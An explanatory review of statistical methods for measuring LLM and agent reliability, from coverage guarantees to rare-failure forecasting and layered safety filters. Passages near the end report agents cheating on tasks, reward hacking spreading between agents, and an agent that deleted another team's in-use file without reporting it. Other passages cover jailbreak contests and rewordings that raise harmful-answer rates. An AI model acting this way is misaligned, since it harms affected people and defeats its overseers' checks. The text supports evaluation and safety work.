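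A developer can check whether a target is achievable before promising it. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the lowest possible failure rate from the share of calibration questions for which no sampled answer is acceptable. If this happens for 150 of 1,000 questions, a developer can't promise a success rate above about 85%. In tests of five models on six datasets, with 20 answers per question, the guarantee usually failed when the target failure rate was below the estimated minimum and held when it was not. Generating more answers lowered the minimum, but each extra answer helped less than the one before.

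The claim filter avoids this problem because it can always delete every claim. The resulting empty answer contains nothing false, but it doesn't answer the question.

### When deployment differs from calibration

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. In the 99% and 59% example, if difficult prompts rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the average success rate drops from 95% to 87%. Someone who sends only difficult prompts will get a success rate of 59%. Separate guarantees for easy and difficult prompts would still hold after such a change in the mix, but not after a change in the kinds of prompts within each group.

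Guarantees often fail when the data change. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested claim filters for models that look up documents before answering. The filters often missed their targets on all three datasets when the calibration data came from a different source than the test data.

A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the prompt changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold calibrated to keep the error rate at or below 10%. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning but kept the old threshold, the error rate was 20.3%. With a prompt in a formal academic style, it was 7.8%. It would have been hard to guess in advance which change was safe.

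*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets and found that changing the temperature or the level of quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) after calibration could break the guarantee. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and testing therefore made the methods look much more reliable than they would be in use. A company that switches to a cheaper, quantized version of its model should calibrate again, even if its users keep asking the same questions.

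## Predicting which outputs will fail and withholding them

Suppose two AI agents each succeed in 80% of their runs. The first always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20%. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task. A company that learns which tasks the first agent fails can give those tasks to people and avoid all of its failures. This doesn't work for the second agent, because it is equally likely to fail on every task.

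A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish the two agents, since both score about 80%. Running each task twice reveals the difference, because the steady agent gets the same result both times on every task, while the erratic agent does so on only 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). More runs widen the gap. On a randomly chosen task run eight times, the steady agent succeeds every time with probability 0.80, and the erratic agent with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.17.

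Retrying, on the other hand, helps only the erratic agent. If a user can recognize a failure and the failure does no harm, a second attempt raises the erratic agent's success rate to 96%, while the steady agent's rate stays at 80%.

### How consistent agents are

Researchers call the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed *pass^k*, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds *pass@k*. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is

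C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. The evaluator then averages these estimates over all tasks. The order matters, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out. Raising the overall success rate of 80% to the eighth power gives 0.17 for both agents, which is wrong for the steady one. Raising each task's observed success rate to the power k is also wrong, because it gives too high a figure on average. With ten runs per task, the erratic agent would appear to have a pass^5 of about 0.41, when the true value is 0.33.

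Results from repeated runs of one task are correlated, like answers to DROP's questions about one passage, so repeated runs don't replace a variety of tasks. When Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.3. Crashes can also distort the results, so *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) excludes runs that failed because of a dead server or an exhausted account.

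Real agents fall between the two extremes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. The last column of the table shows what an agent with the same average would achieve if all tasks were equally risky.

| Model | Average success | All three runs succeed | Same, if all tasks were equally risky |
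|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

All three are closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, so choosing which tasks to give them would prevent many of their failures, but not all. Over ten runs, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

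Some of this inconsistency came from vague instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Removing randomness from word choice helped two smaller models and hurt a third. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%, so a list of tasks that an agent always completes may not stay accurate for long.

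These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, and found that consistency had improved little in two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper scores consistency on a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)², which gives the steady agent 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. A task that an agent always fails also scores 1, which makes sense here because a company can plan around a failure it knows will happen.

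### Assessors and risk curves

An *assessor* is a program that predicts whether a system will succeed on a particular input. Many assessors do this before the system runs, so an attempt that is likely to fail can be skipped. This saves computation and, for an agent, avoids any harm the attempt might do. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, and the other performs better overall but fails at random. They argue that the first is safer because a person can take over at night.

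Someone using an assessor sets a threshold, lets the system answer the inputs that look safe enough, and withholds the rest or sends them to a person. A *risk curve* plots the error rate among the released answers against the answered share, which is the fraction of outputs the system releases. Suppose a system fails on 200 of 1,000 tasks, and an assessor sorts the tasks into three groups: 500 with a 5% failure rate, 300 with 25% and 200 with 50%. The table compares this assessor with a perfect one and a useless one.

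| Answered share | Perfect assessor | Three-group assessor | Useless assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Every curve ends at the system's overall error rate, because at an answered share of 100% the assessor withholds nothing. The further the curve drops as the share shrinks, the more useful the assessor is. For the erratic agent, any assessor that works before the run has a flat curve.

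The AUC summarizes how well an assessor separates successes from failures, but it doesn't measure *calibration*, which is whether tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed 80% of the time. Halving every predicted chance leaves the AUC unchanged but would ruin a rule such as "answer if the chance is at least 90%". Good calibration isn't enough either, because an assessor that predicts 80% for every task is perfectly calibrated for both agents but can't tell any two tasks apart. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but that the ability to tell successes from failures had not improved on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

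Any assessor used before the system runs is also limited because it can predict the chance of success on a question, but not the random variation in a particular answer. In Miller's example from the first section, where these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an assessor with the exact chance for every question would have an AUC of only 0.83. A check on the finished output does not have this limit, because the output shows how that run turned out.

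### How well assessors predict

PredictaBoard pairs 41 language models with 12 simple assessors each. The assessors convert a question's text into numbers and use these to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Most did little better than chance on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. With the error rate limited to 20%, some pairs released a useful share of answers. The share dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for every pair at limits below 5%. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so a developer should compare them at the error rate that the application requires.

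The worst predictions for one version of GPT-4o suggest what its assessor had learned. Among the questions the model got wrong, those the assessor had given the highest chance of success were mostly short and looked easy. One was a sum about shop prices, which it had given a 97% chance. Among the questions the model got right, those given the lowest chance were very long, and many were about law.

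*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each question by the abilities and knowledge it demands. A language model rates the question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and the ability to model other minds, and estimates how hard the answer is to guess. Most questions score from 0 to 5 on each scale. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved in their absence may score 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A simple classifier then learns from a system's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure.

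The evaluation used about 16,000 questions and 15 language models, and compared this method with two assessors that work from the text. The table shows the average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| Assessor | Same tasks as in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

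The ratings also gave well-calibrated predictions. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

On new benchmarks, the word embeddings sometimes predicted worse than chance. Their AUC for GPT-4o was 0.40, so a filter based on them would have tended to withhold the better answers. The ratings were more reliable, but their AUC for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the training questions, few of which were very hard. That problem may be worse for the far stronger models of late 2026, which fail mainly on questions harder than almost any in the training set.

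### Predicting the quality of long outputs

A long summary or a piece of code is rarely simply right or wrong. In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) therefore predict a quality score between 0 and 1 for each finished output, with an interval that should contain the true score 95% of the time. A cautious filter would release an output only if the lower end of its interval met a set minimum. If the minimum were 0.7, the filter would withhold an output with a predicted score of 0.8 and an interval from 0.6 to 1.

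The best method tested has a model answer the same request three times, measures how much the answers agree, and uses past scores to predict the output's score from that agreement. Its typical error was 0.14, and about 16 scored examples were enough to train it. A language model that read the output and predicted the score directly had a typical error of 0.22.

The error varied widely around this average. It was only 0.02 for the fluency of summaries, but nearly all the summaries had similar scores, so predicting the same score for each would have done about as well. The error was 0.36 for whether a generated function call did what it should, which matters more to someone deciding whether to run it.

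Most of the intervals were too narrow. The best method's intervals contained the true score about 79% of the time instead of 95%, and the language model's did so about 44% of the time. A filter that relied on these intervals would release many outputs that scored below its minimum. The conformal methods in the last section could widen the intervals until they contained the true score often enough on average.

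### Rating the verdicts of a panel of judges

Model judges also make mistakes, and someone who relies on them may want to know which verdicts to check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, have a panel of model judges choose between two answers, A and B, and give each majority verdict a risk score without using any human labels.

1. Record the probability that each judge gives to "A is better". Where possible, ask again with the answers in the opposite order or with stricter instructions.
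2. Fit a statistical model that explains these probabilities by the panel's shared preference on the item, each judge's habits and the effect of each change in the question.
3. Use the model to predict each judge's probability from the other judges' responses.
4. Calculate three warning signs: how close the panel's average prediction is to 50%, how uncertain the judges are or how far they depart from their predictions, and how much the verdicts depend on the order or the instructions.
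5. Convert each warning sign into a percentile z, by comparing it with other unlabelled items, and combine the three:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^⅓

One strong warning sign is enough to produce a high risk score. Percentiles of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.99 give a risk score of 0.86, while their ordinary average is 0.66. In one Chatbot Arena battle, every judge picked the answer that the human voter had rejected. The first two warning signs were unremarkable, but the verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers, and the risk score was 0.97.

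The table shows how often panels were wrong on all items and on the half with the lowest risk. The last column uses the best of four simpler scores for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | All items | Safest half | Safest half, best simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| HaluEval, invented facts | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| LLMBar, following instructions | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
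| LLMEval², pairs of answers | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

Simpler scores gave most of the improvement. One of them, for example, averages the judges' probabilities and checks how close the result is to 50%. The new score was better on every benchmark, but only slightly on HaluEval, and the last two benchmarks had fewer than 100 test items each.

On the riskier half of Chatbot Arena, the panel was wrong about 49% of the time, no better than chance, so withholding those verdicts would lose almost nothing. On the riskier half of MMLU, it was still right about 60% of the time, and the safer half contained about 14% of all its MMLU mistakes.

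Mistakes on which the judges agree are the hardest to find. Ba and colleagues compared items on which exactly the same judges had voted for each answer, so the votes could not be used to identify the mistakes. Their score had an average AUC of 0.69 on these items, compared with 0.62 for the best simpler score. The score therefore detects some errors that a vote count misses, but many still remain among the items that look safe.

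The method can't find a mistake that all the judges make confidently and consistently. Suppose they all learned the same outdated drug dose from the same websites. They would agree with each other, match their predictions and give the same verdict in either order, so the risk score would be low. The shared preference in the statistical model is only the panel's opinion, which may be wrong. Finding such a mistake requires outside evidence, such as a current reference book or a doctor. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict. On Chatbot Arena, though, some of the "errors" may be odd votes by users, as with the unanimous panels discussed earlier.

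### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what errors and withheld answers cost. If human review costs r dollars per output and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs c dollars, an output is worth reviewing when its probability of error is above r/c. For the product descriptions discussed earlier, where a review costs $1 and an error costs $5, the threshold is 20%.

The three-group assessor can save money by limiting checks to the riskier descriptions. Releasing 1,000 descriptions unchecked would cost $1,000 in errors, and checking them all would cost the same in wages. Checking only the two riskier groups costs $500 in wages, and the 25 errors left in the unchecked descriptions cost $125, for a total of $625. Checking only the riskiest 200 would cost $700 in total.

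If an error costs $100 instead, the threshold drops to 1%. Even the safest group has a 5% failure rate, so the company should check every output, and the assessor saves nothing. The same thing happened in PredictaBoard when the limit on errors was strict. An assessor is most useful when errors are moderately expensive, or when it can identify a large group of outputs that almost never fail.

When nobody is available to check an output, withholding it means losing it. If a good output is worth v dollars and an error costs c dollars, releasing an output that has probability p of being wrong makes sense when p × c < (1 − p) × v, or p < v/(c + v). For an answer worth $10 and an error that costs $90, the limit is 10%. A system that runs without supervision needs a lower error rate than one whose work a person reviews. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10%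 of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it runs unsupervised.

These rules need calibrated probabilities. A relative score like Ba and colleagues' can't be compared directly with a 20% threshold, because it only ranks items against each other. If the panel became worse at everything, half the items would still rank in the safest half. A developer has to label some outputs at each level of risk to learn how often they fail, and repeat this when the system or its users change.

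Withholding outputs also harms some users more than others. If an assessor rates questions about rare diseases as risky, the people who ask them will often get no answer, and only a separate risk curve for that group would show this. People who do get an answer may trust it too much, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, because they assume the system would have withheld a bad one.

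## Limiting rare failures

An assessor learns to predict failures from examples of them. Some failures are so rare that a developer's tests contain no examples, even though a system with millions of users may produce thousands of them.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^3000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and smaller for any higher rate, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

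A rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

The chance of at least one failure in N independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each use independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 uses, 63% over 1,000 and almost 100% over 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model would produce one harmful answer a day on average. If the answers are independent, about 63% of days would have at least one, and some would have several.

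Small differences between test scores therefore matter more as use grows. Models that give safe answers 99.9% and 99.99% of the time look almost the same on a benchmark, but over 10 million uses the first would give 10,000 unsafe answers and the second 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ this much.

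### When failures are not independent

The rule of three can greatly understate the risk if the trials resemble each other. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 prompts, run 100 times each. If the danger depends on the prompt, the developer has in effect tested only 30 cases, and up to about 10% of prompts could still be dangerous.

Over repeated use, a person's chance of seeing a failure depends on how varied their prompts are, as well as on the average failure rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do. Someone who sends 1,000 different prompts, chosen at random, has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of seeing any, but if that prompt fails, it will fail all 1,000 times. The expected number of failures is one for both people.

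AI agents that work together can also copy each other's failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, so testing single agents would understate the risk in a team. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. Blocking a bad output may therefore not be enough if other agents can still read it.

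### Estimating rates that are too low to count

If a harmful answer to some prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples will contain no example of it about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues get around this with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer the weight

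probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the real model and 0.2 under the unsafe version. About 100 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be that answer. Each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. In tests on small open models, Angell and colleagues estimated rates of this size from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually can't use it on commercial models.

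They also showed that testing each prompt only once can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. With that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. But the judge they used flagged an answer for only 18% of requests to another model, Olmo 3 7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's result.

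Importance sampling measures the risk of a prompt that the evaluator already has. A developer also wants to know the risk of the worst prompt that users will send later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast that risk from a small test.

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that it draws out the harmful behaviour. Even a prompt that the model has always refused may have a p of one in a million.
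2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts this straight line for many kinds of distribution. The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the highest p by the same fraction, which is two thirds in the invented example below.

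| Number of prompts | Highest probability of harm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority of very inaccurate ones probably raised the average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

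They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt has its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous.

For a safety decision, underestimating the risk of a rare failure is usually worse than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalize underestimates more heavily. Jones and colleagues found that their method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

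But those forecasts had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

One possible reason is that a rare kind of prompt may appear in use but not in the test. In one experiment, users tried to make a model reveal a password. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary attacks, so a line fitted to those scores cannot predict how well the optimized ones work.

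Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to fail more predictably. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs safeguards, because without them the forecast improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

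Making the test more like actual use should also help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the internal traffic of Codex, the company's coding agent.

Adding prompts doesn't make up for running each one too few times. A prompt that draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 runs on average will usually draw none in 16, so it looks the same as a prompt that never draws one. Over 1,000 runs, it has a 63% chance of drawing at least one. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate how much this matters in mathematics and programming. From 16 attempts per problem, they worked out the range of possible failure rates after 1,000 attempts. The highest possible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model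 and the problems. Forecasts that look more precise depend on an assumption about how difficulty varies between problems.

### Filtering out rare failures

A developer can also try to catch rare failures before they reach anyone. Suppose the developer filters outputs with the judge from the Rogan–Gladen example, which catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The table shows what happens to a million outputs if about 1.3% are bad, as in that example, and if only 1 in 10,000 is bad.

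| | About 1.3% bad | 1 in 10,000 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 12,800 | 100 |
| Bad outputs flagged | 10,240 | 80 |
| Good outputs flagged | 19,744 | 19,998 |
| Positive predictive value | 34% | 0.4% |
| Bad outputs released | 2,560 | 20 |
| Share of released outputs that are bad | 0.26% | 0.002% |

With t, s and u again standing for the failure rate, the catch rate and the false alarm rate,

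positive predictive value = t·s / (t·s + (1 − t)·u)

A flag multiplies the odds that an output is bad by s/u, which is 40 here. It raises odds of 1 to 77 to about 1 to 2, but raises odds of 1 to 9,999 to only about 1 to 250.

A filter with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. This one catches 80% of the bad outputs in both cases. If a person checks every flagged output for $1, each bad output caught costs about $3 in the first case and about $250 in the second. Spending $250 is too much to catch a mistake in a product description but very little to catch a fatal drug dose. If the filter instead blocks every flagged output without a check, about 250 people in the second case lose a good answer for each bad one it stops.

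### What a second stage changes

Requiring a second filter to confirm each flag will remove many of the false alarms. The table shows several combinations for the case with 100 bad outputs in a million. Each filter catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, except in the last row, where the first filter passes more outputs on to the second.

| Rule | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | Positive predictive value |
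|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 64 | 400 | 14% |
| Both must flag, half of the false alarms shared | 64 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 96 | 39,596 | 0.2% |
| First filter catches 99% and wrongly flags 5%, both must flag, independent errors | 79 | 1,000 | 7% |

Requiring both filters to flag an output removes 98% of the false alarms if their errors are independent, but it misses 16 of the 80 bad outputs that one filter would have caught. If the first filter is made more sensitive, the two together catch nearly as many bad outputs as one ordinary filter, with a twentieth of the false alarms, and the second filter has to examine only 5% of the traffic.

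Correlated errors remove much of the benefit. For example, two filters may both flag the same questions about household cleaning because they contain the word "poison". If the filters share half of their false alarms, the positive predictive value is 0.6%, hardly better than with one filter. When either filter may block an output, shared misses let more bad outputs through. With independent errors, 4 of the 100 bad outputs get past both filters, but 10 do if the second filter misses half of what the first one misses. Filters based on similar language models may well share errors, as Han and Kim's judges did when they disagreed with the same voters.

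Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system that protects Claude against attempts to get help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. More false alarms are acceptable from the probe because its flags lead to another check rather than a refusal. Anthropic found that the probe and the external classifier each detect things the other misses, which is a reason to expect their errors to be less correlated than those of two similar classifiers.

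In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. This rate alone doesn't show how many refusals were correct. At 0.05%, 10 million harmless queries would produce 5,000 mistaken refusals. If users also sent 100 dangerous queries and the system stopped 90 of them, fewer than 2% of all refusals would be correct. If they sent 10,000 and it stopped 9,000, about 64% would be correct. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on production traffic, which would include any correct refusals.

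### What a published rate says about one run

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

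These differences are large enough to help a company choose an agent, if its tasks resemble the scenarios. The rates also help it plan. At a rate of 0.8%, 1,000 runs would include about eight cheats, and 100 independent runs would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

The rate for a particular task could be very different from the average. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a company that chose it for work resembling the one bad scenario would see it cheat in about a fifth of runs.

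A model's cheating rate also doesn't show whether a particular finished run was honest. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Knowing that the agent seldom cheats would not have helped that team, but checking whether anyone was using the file could have prevented the deletion. A high cheating rate doesn't necessarily mean that a given run was dishonest either, since Gemini 3.8 Flash did not cheat in about 37% of its runs.

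Low rates also depend heavily on how well evaluators detect cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. False alarms would raise the measured rates, as in the AILuminate example. A 1% false alarm rate alone would exceed GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in Gray Swan's tests.

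### Users who search for failures

An average failure rate is a poor guide to what users can achieve if they try many prompts, learn from refusals and reuse whatever works. In the November 2026 round of Gray Swan's public contests, where people try to make models break their rules, the most resistant model was GPT-6.1 Terra, which broke its rules in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

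Real attempts are far from independent. Gray Swan also reports that 4,508 contestants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a contestant who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The contestants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 26% ever succeeded, and those who did averaged 133 successes. Some of the others may have given up after a few tries, but skill and the reuse of successful attacks probably explain much of the difference, so 2.8% overestimates the chance of success per attempt for most contestants and underestimates it for the best ones.

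Even a simple search can find wordings that make a rare failure much more likely. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. The average over all 26 versions gives the chance of a harmful answer when someone picks a version at random, but a person who tried them all would soon find the one that worked.

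Forecasts based on ordinary traffic don't solve this problem because, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, and those prompts would differ from the traffic behind the forecast. The effort needed to find a failure is often more informative than a rate. Anthropic's red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours of testing its two-stage system and found one high-risk vulnerability. That is a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, but anyone who learned of the vulnerability could have used it repeatedly until Anthropic fixed it. The 1,700 hours give a better idea of how much work an attacker would need to find another.

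Successful attacks also vary in how useful they are to the attacker. Anthropic found that some ways of getting past its safeguards made the model much less capable, so an attacker who uses them may get a wrong answer. These methods lowered the model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as little as 32%.
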